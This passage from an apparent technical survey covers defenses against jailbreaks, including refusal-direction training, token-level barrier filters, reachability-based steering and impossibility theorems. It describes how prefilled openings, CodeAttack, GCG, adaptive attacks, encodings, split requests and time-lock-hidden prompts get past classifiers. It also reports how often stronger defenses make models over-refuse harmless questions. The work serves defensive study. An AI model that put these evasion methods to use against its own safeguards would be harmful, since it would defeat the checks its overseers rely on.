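For the 2% figure, an attack counted as a failure if any check stopped the answer, even if the user had already seen some harmful text. The four attacks were standard ones built to defeat a model's refusals, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would withstand an attacker who tries to deceive it. The Linear Probe needs access to the model's internal vectors, which users of many commercial services don't have.

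Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, return to training but make it harder for the model. They start from the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average internal vector for harmful prompts and its average for harmless ones. If r is this direction, scaled to length one, then replacing a vector h by

h′ = h − (r · h) r

removes the part of h that points along r. In many chat models this is enough to switch off refusals. Successful attack prompts also reduce this part of the vector, so Xie and colleagues use its removal to simulate an attack during training.

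DeepRefusal selects each layer with probability one half, and then each token position in a selected layer with probability one half, so it removes the refusal direction at about a quarter of the possible positions. The model has to learn to refuse anyway, including after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. CodeAttack disguises a request as a programming task, and the attack in the last row removes the refusal direction while the model is answering.

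| Attack | Original model | Recovery training only | DeepRefusal | DeepRefusal without harmful openings in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening | 86.8% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 83.7% |
| CodeAttack | 87.1% | 46.7% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| GCG | 24% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Refusal direction removed | 92.5% | 77.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Recovery training alone mostly protected the model against prefilled openings, the attack it was designed for, but left it open to the other attacks. Training the model to refuse without its refusal direction was not enough alone either. As the last column shows, a model trained this way, but never shown harmful openings in training, still continued them 84% of the time.

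The combination did not work everywhere. On Mistral-7B, training reduced CodeAttack's success rate only from 86.5% to 73.5%. Programming tasks also produced the failure that Gu and colleagues analysed, so a builder should test them separately. On Llama-2-7B, attacks that removed the refusal direction still succeeded in 36.9% of cases.

The training also has drawbacks. Over-refusal on Llama-3-8B was 20% with recovery training alone, 28.5% with DeepRefusal at the recommended setting, and 49.5% when the training removed the direction everywhere. The model's conversation quality score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of ten.

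### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out a line of reasoning before its answer, so the first token it generates belongs to the reasoning. Gu and colleagues found that refusals from several newer commercial models also start with "I", but they tested their filter only on four chat models. Moving it to a reasoning model raises the question of where it should act, since the sum now has another factor:

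P(harm | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · Σ_o P(o | x, r) · P(harm | x, r, o)

Here r is the whole reasoning text and o is the opening of the answer. Forcing the first generated token sets only the first token of r. Forcing o happens after the model has written all of r, which may already have determined the outcome.

Fixing the first reasoning token is unlikely to do much, judging by *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026). The paper tested whether eventual refusal could be predicted at the first reasoning token in four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A simple classifier using the model's internal vector at that token was right in 76% to 88% of cases, with refusals and compliant answers weighted equally. A classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance. The information that predicted refusal had mostly formed inside the model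 by the end of the prompt.

The next stretch of reasoning matters more. Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight answers from each. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, so an even split scores one and full agreement scores zero. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average score was below 0.2, about the same as for a 95% to 5% split. The rest of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome, even when it appeared to weigh arguments on both sides.

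A similar experiment suggests that the reasoning may matter more. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five lines of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each line. Answers that followed the same reasoning agreed much more often than answers that shared only a prompt. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome barely varied once the reasoning was fixed.

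The researchers then examined 32 prompts per model for which different lines of reasoning led to different outcomes. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one harmful request, an opening sentence that treated the question as the model's own led to an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1. A sentence with almost the same content that noted someone else was asking led to refusal every time. The same sentences had similar effects on another model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually.

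The two studies are compatible. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, most of which had a fairly predictable outcome, while Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts whose outcome was uncertain. An attacker would look for these uncertain prompts. On them, a defender could gain a lot by controlling the first sentence of the reasoning, at least in models trained by imitation, but controlling a single word such as "I" would not be enough. All the opening sentences that Yamaguchi and colleagues list for that request begin with "Okay".

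Good reasoning can still end in a harmful answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) examines several reasoning models with incomplete safety training. A classifier that read their internal vectors found a strong tendency to refuse during the reasoning, but this dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which are fixed and close the reasoning before the answer starts. A filter that acted only at the beginning of the reasoning would miss this drop.

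Checks partway through an answer carry over better. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions of their method on a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Rethinking did less well there than on models with stronger safety training, but the Linear Probe still stopped nearly all the prefilled harmful answers. The model's vectors therefore still contained a usable signal of harm, even where the model seldom went on to refuse.

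Other attempts to steer the reasoning itself have been less successful. Ri and colleagues tried several methods that intervene while a model reasons. These either had little effect or reduced harmful answers while increasing over-refusal.

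## Filtering or correcting every token

A filter on the opening of an answer stops acting after a few tokens, but attacks that disguise a request can produce harmful text later. A filter that acts on every token can react to what the model has written so far. But it has to succeed hundreds of times per answer, and the theorem for the steered first token covers only one pass.

### Why one safe pass doesn't secure the next

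After a safe pass, the system appends the predicted token t to the prompt x. The last vector in the next pass is the raw vector of t, which the filter has never steered. The safe set also changes, because the score depends on the whole text, so a vector that was safe at the end of one pass may be unsafe in the next. The drift changes too, because the model has one more token to attend to.

To chain the passes together, a defender needs a further condition:

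if x is admissible, then x followed by t is admissible, for every t that the model may write

The first-token theorem does not imply this. A filter that chooses tokens could try to enforce it by testing each candidate before accepting one, but that works only if at least one candidate passes.

### Texts with no safe continuation

A dead end is a safe text that every continuation eventually makes unsafe. Let S0 be the set of all texts with a clearance of zero or more. Let S1 contain the texts in S0 that one more token can turn into another text in S0, let S2 contain those that one more token can turn into a text in S1, and so on. A text in S20 can stay safe for at least 20 more tokens. A dead end belongs to S0 but not to every later set. Because the vocabulary is finite, a text that belongs to every set can be continued safely forever.

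A text with high clearance can still have no safe continuation. For example, a text might have two permitted next tokens, one leading to a clearance of 0.3 and the other to 0.05. If every continuation of the first is unsafe but the second can be continued safely, a filter that looks one token ahead will accept both, and one that prefers high clearance will wrongly choose the first.

A filter may have to stop a model from revealing a password when the model has already written "The password is". That text is safe because it reveals nothing, but nearly everything the model is likely to write next is unsafe. The sentence could still continue safely with "not something I can share", and a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens will often allow such a continuation. But the model may give it a tiny probability, and the classifier has to recognise the half-finished sentence as safe.

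A strict rule can also create dead ends. With a clearance of 0.4 and a retention factor of 0.8, the next token must leave a clearance of at least 0.32. If the best candidate leaves 0.30, the rule forbids every token, even though the text could safely continue.

The simplest remedy is to let the model stop at any time. If the score excludes the end-of-text marker, stopping leaves the clearance h unchanged, and h is at least r·h whenever h is zero or more. Stopping from a safe text therefore always satisfies the rule. The drawback is that the answer breaks off in the middle of a sentence.

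### Removing tokens that fail the test

Miyaoka and Inoue introduced the stepwise rule h(next) ≥ r·h(now) in *CBF-LLM* (2024) and tested it more fully in their 2025 paper. At each step, the filter goes through the candidate tokens from most to least probable, scores the text that each would produce, and sets the probability of every token that fails the rule to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and the model samples from them.

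(An implementer who compares the two papers should watch the notation. The earlier one uses a constant equal to 1 − r, so its strictest setting is zero, and one of its formulas has the inequality sign the wrong way round. The pseudocode has it right. At r = 0 the rule is an ordinary blocklist that rejects only tokens that make the text unsafe.)

Miyaoka and Inoue prove that, among all distributions that use only permitted tokens, the renormalised one has the smallest KL divergence from the model's original distribution. If the permitted tokens originally had a total probability of p, the divergence is −ln p, which is about 0.1 when the filter removes 10% of the probability and about 3 when it removes 95%.

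The second case is the one to expect under attack, and renormalising can then magnify the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a prompt leads the model to put 95% of its probability on harmful tokens that the filter rejects, 4% on harmful tokens that it wrongly accepts, and 1% on harmless tokens. If the filter ended the answer whenever the model drew a rejected token, a harmful token would get through 4% of the time. Renormalising over the remaining 5% raises that to 80%. A builder can guard against this by ending the answer when p falls below some limit.

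The search procedure also needs a limit because it continues until it has found a fixed number of permitted tokens (30 in the experiments), and the published pseudocode has no exit if the vocabulary contains fewer. A working version should accept a shorter list and stop generating if the list is empty.

Miyaoka and Inoue ran the test with Llama 3 8B and a sentiment classifier. The clearance was the classifier's score for "positive" minus the larger of its scores for "negative" and "neutral". They used the first five tokens of 50 Reddit posts as prompts, choosing openings that scored as positive but that the unfiltered model continued in a neutral or negative way. The model then generated up to 30 more tokens, and another language model rated how positive and how natural the results were.

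| Retention factor r | Rejected tokens per text | Positivity | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 0 | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0.114 |
| 0 | 368 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.141 |
| 0.2 | 299 | 0.356 | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 469 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 0.137 |
| 0.6 | 335 | 0.350 | 0.347 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 575 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 0.140 |
| 1 | about 10,500 | 0.660 | 0.324 | 0.548 |

The results show no clear trend between r = 0 and r = 0.8, and 50 texts are too few to show that 299 rejections rather than 368 is a real improvement over a blocklist. At r = 1, where no token may lower the clearance, the filter rejected about 350 candidates for every token it kept. In the published example at that setting, the text soon turned into cheerful hashtags, including one that was not a word. This is roughly what happens near a dead end, where the filter still finds permitted tokens, but only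 among those to which the model gives very low probability.

The filter's results also depend heavily on the score it uses. Its own classifier's verdict stayed positive throughout, but for r up to 0.8 the second model's average positivity rating rose only from 0.24 to between 0.35 and 0.39.

The experiment used ordinary posts as starting texts and aimed for positive sentiment. The mechanism can keep a score above a threshold for 30 tokens under these conditions, but the experiment did not test prompts written to mislead the classifier or to leave the filter with no acceptable continuation.

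The guarantee also requires the text to be safe at the start. Because the text includes the prompt, a prompt that the classifier scores as unsafe can begin with a clearance of, say, −0.4. With r = 0.5, the rule then requires at least −0.2 after one token, −0.1 after two and so on, a minimum that approaches zero but never reaches it. With r = 0, the first token would have to make the whole text safe, and there may be no token that does.

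From a safe start, the guaranteed clearance shrinks geometrically. If it begins at 0.5 and r is 0.8, then after n tokens the rule guarantees only

0.5 × 0.8ⁿ

The guaranteed clearance is 0.054 after ten tokens and 0.043 after eleven. The actual clearance may be much higher, but an attacker who can lower it as fast as the rule allows will soon bring the text to a point where a small classifier error is enough to defeat the filter. Guaranteeing 0.05 after 500 tokens would take a retention factor r of about 0.995, which is close to the setting that produced the hashtags. Tightening the threshold by 0.05 and leaving r unchanged is easier. The rule then keeps the clearance from the original threshold above 0.05 as long as some token satisfies the rule.

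Miyaoka and Inoue also tested a version that looks three tokens ahead, because a filter that judges every token can reject sentences that start negative but end positive, such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" The model proposes blocks of three tokens, the filter discards any block that would leave the text breaking the rule, and the model picks from the rest. With two acceptable blocks to choose from, 0% of the final texts were non-positive, compared with 30% for a method that takes the best of two blocks. With five blocks, both methods reached 0%.

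This version checks only every third token, so the text can be unsafe between checks. It also keeps sampling until enough blocks have passed. If a prompt makes only one block in a thousand acceptable, finding five acceptable ones takes 5,000 attempts on average.

### Correcting the model's internal state

A filter can change the vector from which the model computes tokens instead of removing tokens. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter, BarrierSteer, which edits the last token's vector at layer 20 during each pass. It has much more direct control than a filter that steers the first token, because its correction changes the clearance at once and doesn't have to travel through attention, where a longer prompt would dilute it.

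In exchange, the defender has to learn its clearance from examples. Tran and colleagues ran nine known types of attack against each model, using 320 harmful requests, and had a classifier label every answer as safe or unsafe. They recorded the layer-20 vector at each token of every answer, which gave about 2.75 million vectors per model, and gave each vector the label of the whole answer. They then trained four small neural networks to learn barriers, b1 to b4. All four barriers should be positive for vectors from safe answers, and at least one should be negative for vectors from unsafe answers.

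For a single barrier b, let z be the present vector, z₋ the vector at the previous token, and v = z − z₋ the movement between them. If b(z) is negative, the filter looks for the movement u closest to v that satisfies

∇b(z) · u + c · b(z) ≥ 0

and replaces z with z₋ + u. The constant c is the steering strength. The solution has the same form as the formula for the steered first token, so the filter doesn't need a search.

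How much this helps depends on where the previous token was. If we treat the barrier as a straight slope over such a short distance, a correction gives

b(corrected) ≈ b(z₋) + c · |b(z)|

When c = 0.1 and the barrier has just dropped from 0.2 to −0.3, the correction raises it to about 0.23, which is safe. If the barrier was already −0.3 at the previous token and has not changed, the correction raises it only to −0.27. If it has risen from −0.5 to −0.3, the filter leaves it there because it is already rising faster than the rule requires. The correction is therefore effective against a sudden fall but much less effective against a prompt that puts the model in the unsafe region before the answer begins.

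Tran and colleagues prove a local guarantee. If the vector moves as their one-step model predicts, a state inside the learned safe set stays inside, and the violation of a state outside it is multiplied by e^(−c) with each correction, a drop of about 10% when c is 0.1. But the proof applies the movement u to the current vector, while the program applies it to the previous one, which is why the violation in the last example doesn't shrink.

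According to the paper's appendix, the method gives no worst-case guarantee. The barriers come from a finite set of examples, and a vector they rate as safe can still lead to harmful text after the remaining layers. A single correction may also fail to bring the vector into the safe set.

The experiments used 80 harmful requests that were not used in training. The first pair of figures in each row gives the average success rate of the nine known attacks, without and with the filter. The second pair gives the success rate of an adaptive attack. The last gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model refused.

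| Model | Known attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.83% | 74% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.66% | 62% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.28% | 72% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% |

The filter is nearly perfect against known attacks on all four models. But its barriers were trained on the same nine types of attack, so these results mainly show that they recognise familiar attacks on new requests. On Gemma-2-9B, the attack success rate rose from zero in that test to 53% when the attack could adapt, with a standard deviation of 23 points over five runs. A cruder method, which removes a fixed direction from the vector, limited the adaptive attack's success rate on Gemma-2-9B to 32%, but it made the model much worse at mathematics and raised over-refusal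 to 43%.

Llama2-7B is the exception, with a 1.6% success rate for the adaptive attack. The model itself may be part of the reason, because just adding safety reminders to its prompts cut the same attack's success rate to 2%. However, the reminders raised over-refusal to 68%, while the filter hardly changed over-refusal.

The paper gives the steering strength for the table as 0.01, but according to its detailed results, the figures for every model except Qwen2-1.5B come from a strength of 0.1. A builder who used 0.01 would not reproduce those figures. At that strength, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, slightly more often than with no filter, and 61% of the time on Ministral-8B.

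Turning the strength up further can be expensive:

| Model and strength | Adaptive attack | Harmless questions refused | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, 1.0 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% |
| Ministral-8B, 0.1 | 19.6% | 21.0% | 63.1% |
| Ministral-8B, 0.2 | 11.3% | 68.3% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 0.1 | 53% | 32.0% | 71.9% |
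| Gemma-2-9B, 1.0 | 67% | 34.2% | 65.3% |

On Qwen2-1.5B, a filter strong enough to nearly stop the attack also makes the model refuse three quarters of the harmless questions. On Ministral-8B, doubling the filter's strength from 0.1 to 0.2 more than triples over-refusal and cuts the score on school mathematics from 63% to 10%. On Gemma-2-9B, increasing the strength doesn't help at all, probably because the attack has found vectors that the barriers rate as safe, where the filter doesn't intervene at any strength.

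The method is fast, taking 2.4 milliseconds to correct a token on Qwen2-1.5B. Generating a full set of test answers took 39 seconds with the method and 35 without it, compared with 102 for an earlier method that searches for each correction.

Defenders can also train barriers for different kinds of harm separately and combine them. The combined barrier is a smooth version of the minimum,

B = −(1/κ) · ln( e^(−κ·b1) + … + e^(−κ·bK) )

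where K is the number of barriers and κ sets how closely B follows the lowest one. B is never above the true minimum and can be as much as ln(K)/κ below it. With four barriers and κ = 100, as in the attack experiments, the gap is at most 0.014.

Tran and colleagues chose κ = 0.01 for a test with 14 barriers, each trained on one category of harm. The share of harmful answers fell from 22.8% without a filter to 0.9%, compared with an average of 4.7% for a single barrier. But with this κ, the gap can be as large as 264. Unless the barriers take values in the hundreds, B is far below zero in every state, so the filter requires an enormous correction as soon as any one barrier is negative. With κ = 50, the harmful share was 7.6%, so much of the improvement may come from the size of the correction. Tran and colleagues report no over-refusal for this test. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B with four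 barriers, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut the general knowledge score from 71% to 44%, which suggests that combining barriers loosely can make the model less capable.

### Predicting where a text is heading

BarrierSteer's barriers already learn, to some extent, to predict whether an answer will turn out harmful. Every vector in training gets the label of the finished answer, so a vector from the harmless opening words of a harmful answer is labelled unsafe. Other filters are explicitly designed to make this prediction, which is one way to avoid dead ends.

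Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, borrow a technique that engineers use for aircraft and cars. Reachability analysis starts from the failures and works backwards to all the states that lead to them. For text, let ℓ(z) be the clearance of a state, here 0.5 minus the probability that a classifier gives to the text being offensive. The filter estimates

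V(z) = the lowest value of ℓ from now until the end of the answer, if nobody intervenes

A negative V predicts that the answer will become offensive later, even if the text so far is fine. The system can then stop, or it can try small random changes to the current vector and keep the version with the highest V.

A neural network learns V from recorded answers, in one of two ways. It can simply learn the clearance of the finished text. Or it can learn from each token to the one before, using

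V(now) = (1 − λ) · ℓ(now) + λ · min( ℓ(now), V(next) )

with λ slightly below one. This discount makes training more stable but shortens the warning. Take an answer whose clearance is 0.4 at every token except the last, where it falls to −0.2. Working backwards with λ = 0.9, V is negative for only the three tokens before the failure. With λ = 0.99, it is negative for 40.

Karnik and Bansal make the strong assumption that the model always picks the most probable token, so each state has exactly one future. If the model draws tokens at random, V describes only one of many possible answers. They also reduce the state to one vector from layer 20, leaving out everything the model has stored about earlier tokens. Two prompts can produce similar vectors at some point and still lead to different endings, so an attacker can look for a prompt whose vector resembles those of harmless answers.

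V describes what happens without intervention, so a negative V doesn't prove that the text is beyond correction. To establish that, the filter would need the best outcome over all possible corrections. Karnik and Bansal define the unsafe region by that best outcome but compute V instead.

They trained the filter for five open models and tested it on three collections of prompts, two of which they had not used in training. On the first collection, it predicted unsafe answers considerably more accurately than two earlier methods. All three collections existed before the filter, so nobody had written the prompts to defeat it. They also measured success with the same offensiveness classifier they had used to train the filter, so an unsafe answer that the classifier missed would have counted as safe.

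Pandya and colleagues do include the best response in their calculation. Their filter protects agents, which are language models that act for someone, and judges whole actions, such as a purchase or a steering command, rather than single tokens. An action's value is the smaller of two numbers: the margin from failure right after it, and the expected value of the next situation if the agent then acts as safely as it can. A negative value triggers the fallback policy.

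The margin depends on consequences, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in an account, rather than the wording. This removes one weakness of text filters, since a politely phrased order that empties the account still scores badly. The filter learns by trial and error in a simulator, which has to resemble the world where the agent will work. It can then protect several different agents without access to their weights. In simulated driving, online commerce and driver assistance, it predicted failures more accurately than guardrails that judge the text, without making the agents worse at their tasks.

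Because the definition uses an expected value, the filter can approve actions that an adversary can exploit. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of leading to a situation worth 1 and a 10% chance of leading to one worth −0.5. The expected value is 0.85, so the filter approves the action. If an adversary decides which situation occurs, the result is −0.5. The method assumes that the world behaves as it did in the training simulations, where nothing was trying to make the agent fail.

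### Taking tokens back

A text generator, unlike a car, can undo its recent steps by deleting tokens that nobody has read. A filter that can do this doesn't need to detect every dead end in advance. When it reaches one, it removes the last few tokens, rules out that path, and tries another. The three-token version of Miyaoka and Inoue's filter does this on a small scale by discarding failed blocks before they become part of the text.

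A filter that can backtrack to the start and try every alternative will find a safe answer of a given length whenever one exists, but the search may take far too long. Two candidates at each of 20 positions already make more than a million paths. A real system has to give up at some point, so it needs a limit on how far it backtracks and a fallback, such as a refusal.

Attackers can exploit the retries to use up the defender's computing power, which would be enough for some of them. If one in five 20-token blocks fails the check, the filter needs an average of 1.25 attempts per block. If a prompt raises the failure rate to 99%, the average rises to 100 attempts, or 2,000 tokens generated for every 20 kept.

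Retries also give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. In a version of the earlier example that uses whole blocks, 95% of blocks are harmful and rejected, 4% are harmful but accepted, and 1% are harmless. The chance that a harmful block gets through is 4% with one attempt, 18% with up to five, and 51% with up to 20. A long series of rejections is evidence that something is wrong with the prompt, and refusing after two or three rejections has little effect on ordinary requests.

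Taking tokens back also conflicts with showing the answer as the model writes it. The filter can retract only what the user has not yet seen, so a service has to delay its output by at least as many tokens as the filter may need to remove.

### When the attacker can reply

In a conversation, the attacker moves again after every answer. A barrier across turns therefore has to allow for the next message as well as the next token. Let x be the conversation so far, m the user's next message and a the model's answer. The stepwise condition becomes

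for every m there is an a such that h(x, m, a) ≥ r · h(x)

The defender may choose the answer after seeing the message, but must have a suitable answer for every message. A refusal would do in most conversations, but whether it always satisfies the condition depends on what the score covers. If the classifier rates the whole conversation, a sufficiently hostile message may push the clearance below zero, and a polite refusal may not raise it back above zero. If the classifier rates only the model's words, a refusal always counts as safe, but so does "Yes, the second one", even in answer to a harmful question.

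Looking several turns ahead leads to a value that alternates between the two sides:

V(x) = the minimum over m of the maximum over a of min( h(x, m, a), V(x, m, a) )

This calculation uses the worst message, whereas Pandya and colleagues use the average one. No one can try every message, so in practice the minimum would cover only the attacks the defender includes in training, and V would be too high for the rest.

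Gradual escalation is the main danger. If each turn may use up a fifth of the remaining clearance, a conversation that begins at 0.5 can fall below 0.05 after eleven turns, even though every turn passes the check. The classifier then has to be accurate to within 0.05 on a long conversation in which an opponent wrote half the text. Soatto and colleagues made the related claim that a user with enough turns can steer a chatbot to almost any meaningful state. A defender can set a minimum clearance for the whole conversation in advance and block any answer that would go below it.

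Tran and colleagues list multi-turn conversations among the settings that future tests should cover. Their results for single requests don't automatically apply to these conversations, because earlier turns change the vectors on which the barriers operate.

### How small risks add up

Even a very reliable filter has many chances to fail in a long answer. If it fails with a probability of 0.1% at each token, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 500 tokens is

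1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

Miyaoka and Inoue mention that one could relax their condition so that the chosen token only has to satisfy it with a stated probability. To keep the chance of a failure in 500 tokens below 1%, the failure rate per token has to be about one in 50,000, so a tolerance of 0.1%, or one in 1,000, would be too loose.

Failures at different tokens are rarely independent. The texts that a classifier receives at tokens 200 and 201 are almost identical, so if it misclassifies one, it will probably misclassify the other. With an average failure rate of 0.1% per token, the chance that a 500-token answer contains a failure can range from 0.1%, if all the failures fall in the same few answers, to 50%, if no answer contains more than one.

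If 1% of prompts cause a failure rate of 10% per token and all other prompts cause none, the average is still 0.1% per token, but only about 1% of answers contain a failure instead of 39%. This is a great improvement for a service with ordinary users, but an attacker can use any prompt from the bad 1% to cause a failure almost every time. Dependence between tokens can therefore reduce the share of answers that contain a failure without making the filter harder to defeat.

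There is a version of the calculation that holds for any kind of dependence. Let p_k be the probability of a failure at token k, given this prompt and everything the model has written so far without a failure. If p_k is never more than p, whatever the prompt and the text, then the chance of a failure within n tokens is at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The difficulty lies in knowing p, which has to cover the worst text that an attacker can bring about.

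Repeated checking also helps the defender, because a harmful answer usually needs many tokens and the filter can detect harm at any of them. If it had an independent 5% chance of detecting harm at each token, it would catch 99.4% of harmful answers that are 100 tokens long. But a prompt that makes the classifier miss harm at one token is likely to make it miss harm at others, so 100 checks may be worth only a few independent ones. Adding a second classifier that makes different mistakes can help more than many further checks by the first.

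False alarms accumulate in the same way. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tokens, independently, will flag at least one token in 39% of harmless 500-token answers. If it ends the answer whenever it flags a token, the over-refusal will be intolerable. If it only picks another word or slightly adjusts a vector, most readers will never notice, so a filter that corrects tokens can be far more sensitive than one that ends the answer.

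## What can be promised for every prompt

The filters described so far all control a score, which only stands in for harm. For any prompt x,

P(harm | x) ≤ P(h < 0 | x) + P(harm and h ≥ 0 | x)

A perfect barrier makes the first term zero but doesn't reduce the second, which is the chance that a text is harmful but the score rates it as safe. The adaptive attack on BarrierSteer probably worked by finding vectors that the learned barriers accept, which raises the second term.

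Harmful text may be in a form the classifier doesn't recognise, such as a code. Several harmless answers can also add up to something harmful. The meaning of other answers depends on the question. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give the example of "Once a year", which is a sensible answer when someone asks how often to file a tax report but a terrible one when they ask how often to shower.

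A better classifier narrows this gap. According to several theorems, no filter can close it completely, but each theorem's premises hold for only some filters.

### Programs, codes and assembled parts

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) first consider answers that contain programs. They apply Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program does. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it does. Acting as malware is such a property, so no filter can classify every program correctly, whether the filter reads the prompt or the answer.

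The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not technically apply to real computers, but they point out that malware is hard to detect in practice too. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that releases only the programs it can verify are harmless. Such a filter will never release a harmful program, but it will also reject many harmless ones.

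Their second theorem covers texts of limited length and has three premises. First, the model can transform its answer in any reversible way the user describes. Second, the user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter's operator doesn't know which transformations the user knows. Third, a coded text counts as harmful if the original does and the reader can decode it. Under these premises, a filter that judges only the answer must forbid either everything or nothing.

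The proof relies on the fact that, for any permitted text and any forbidden one, some reversible transformation turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The permitted text might therefore be an encoding of the forbidden one, so the filter has to forbid it as well.

The description of a transformation that turns a long harmful document into "Good morning" has to contain the document, and a user who can write that description doesn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues note that real attackers usually don't know which outputs the filter permits, so they would need a code that works without this knowledge. A short, general code works without it, but its output often looks unlike ordinary writing, which gives a filter something to detect.

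They say the theorem does not apply to filters that judge the prompt and answer together, and they did not consider methods that use the model's internal representations. It therefore does not cover Miyaoka and Inoue's filter, which scores the whole text including the prompt, or BarrierSteer, which reads internal vectors. It would apply to a filter that scores only the model's answer.

A third argument applies to all of these filters. A user can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. Every conversation satisfies the barrier condition, because only the combination is harmful. Even if a filter permits only two answers, the user can have the model report a forbidden text one binary digit per conversation, so a text of 8,000 digits takes 8,000 conversations.

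The user must know how to put the parts together, which can be a serious obstacle. Getting a model to write every letter of the alphabet, for example, doesn't give the user any secret information. The extreme case also works only if the model follows the instructions reliably and the input filter lets them through. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring. A token-level filter can't replace these measures, because it works within a single conversation.

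### Filters with less computing power than the model

A prompt can also hide its meaning from a filter that has less time to compute than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this with time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

A toy version starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4, and get the same result from 2⁴. If 77 is replaced by a number hundreds of digits long, nobody else can find its two factors in practice. Cryptographers also believe that nobody can do the squarings faster without the factors, even with many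 computers in parallel.

The construction hides a message in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. When a language model generates an ordinary prompt, random digits are used to pick each word. The attacker replaces these digits with a puzzle and an encrypted message, which also look random, so the resulting prompts are almost indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The constructed model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the message and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time.

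The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist and that ordinary prompts vary enough to hide a message. It proves that for some models, every sufficiently fast prompt filter fails, but it does not prove that ordinary chat models are like this. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real ones before, citing the theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network in 2016. Their result matters most to a builder who has to put a filter on a model from an untrusted source.

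The theorem applies to any part of a token-level filter that decides from the prompt alone, using much less computation than the model. Examples are the admissibility check at the first layer and a detector that decides whether to force a refusal. A filter that reads vectors from later layers may do better, since the model has already done some of the heavy computation. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that reads the answer, because the constructed model's answer can be openly harmful.

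Two related theorems show that an attacker can defeat more powerful prompt filters, including any that run in polynomial time (the usual standard for an efficient algorithm). Both require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key for encrypting messages to it. Another result shows that if a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, a hidden instruction can survive them too. Rewriting prompts that fail a check is therefore not a general defense.

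Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters, including those with more computing power than the model. For any model, they construct a second model and a standard of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful. No efficient filter can tell these outputs apart from the first model's. The standard rates a text as harmful if a puzzle hidden in its word choices contains a harmful message, and the filter cannot access this standard when it runs.

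Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem concerns answers whose consequences are hard to judge, such as a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. It applies to token-level filters like Miyaoka and Inoue's that judge only the prompt and the text of the answer.

### Prompts that bring out a rare behaviour

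The third group of results is about the model that the filter has to control. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model without a prompt as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊

The weight w (α in the paper) may be tiny, but it has to be greater than zero. A prompt s changes the odds between the two parts according to Bayes' rule:

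odds of P₋ after s = w / (1 − w) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

If the prompt consists of sentences that the badly behaved part would write, each one tends to raise these odds. The natural logarithm of the odds rises by at least d (β in the paper) per sentence on average, so the odds grow roughly exponentially with the length of the prompt. A very small w only means that the prompt must be longer to make the odds high.

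To state the theorem, Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1 and assume that the badly behaved part's average score stays at or below some negative level, whatever the prompt. For any ε, a prompt then exists that brings the whole model's average score below that level plus ε. Its length in sentences is

(1/d) · ( ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 )

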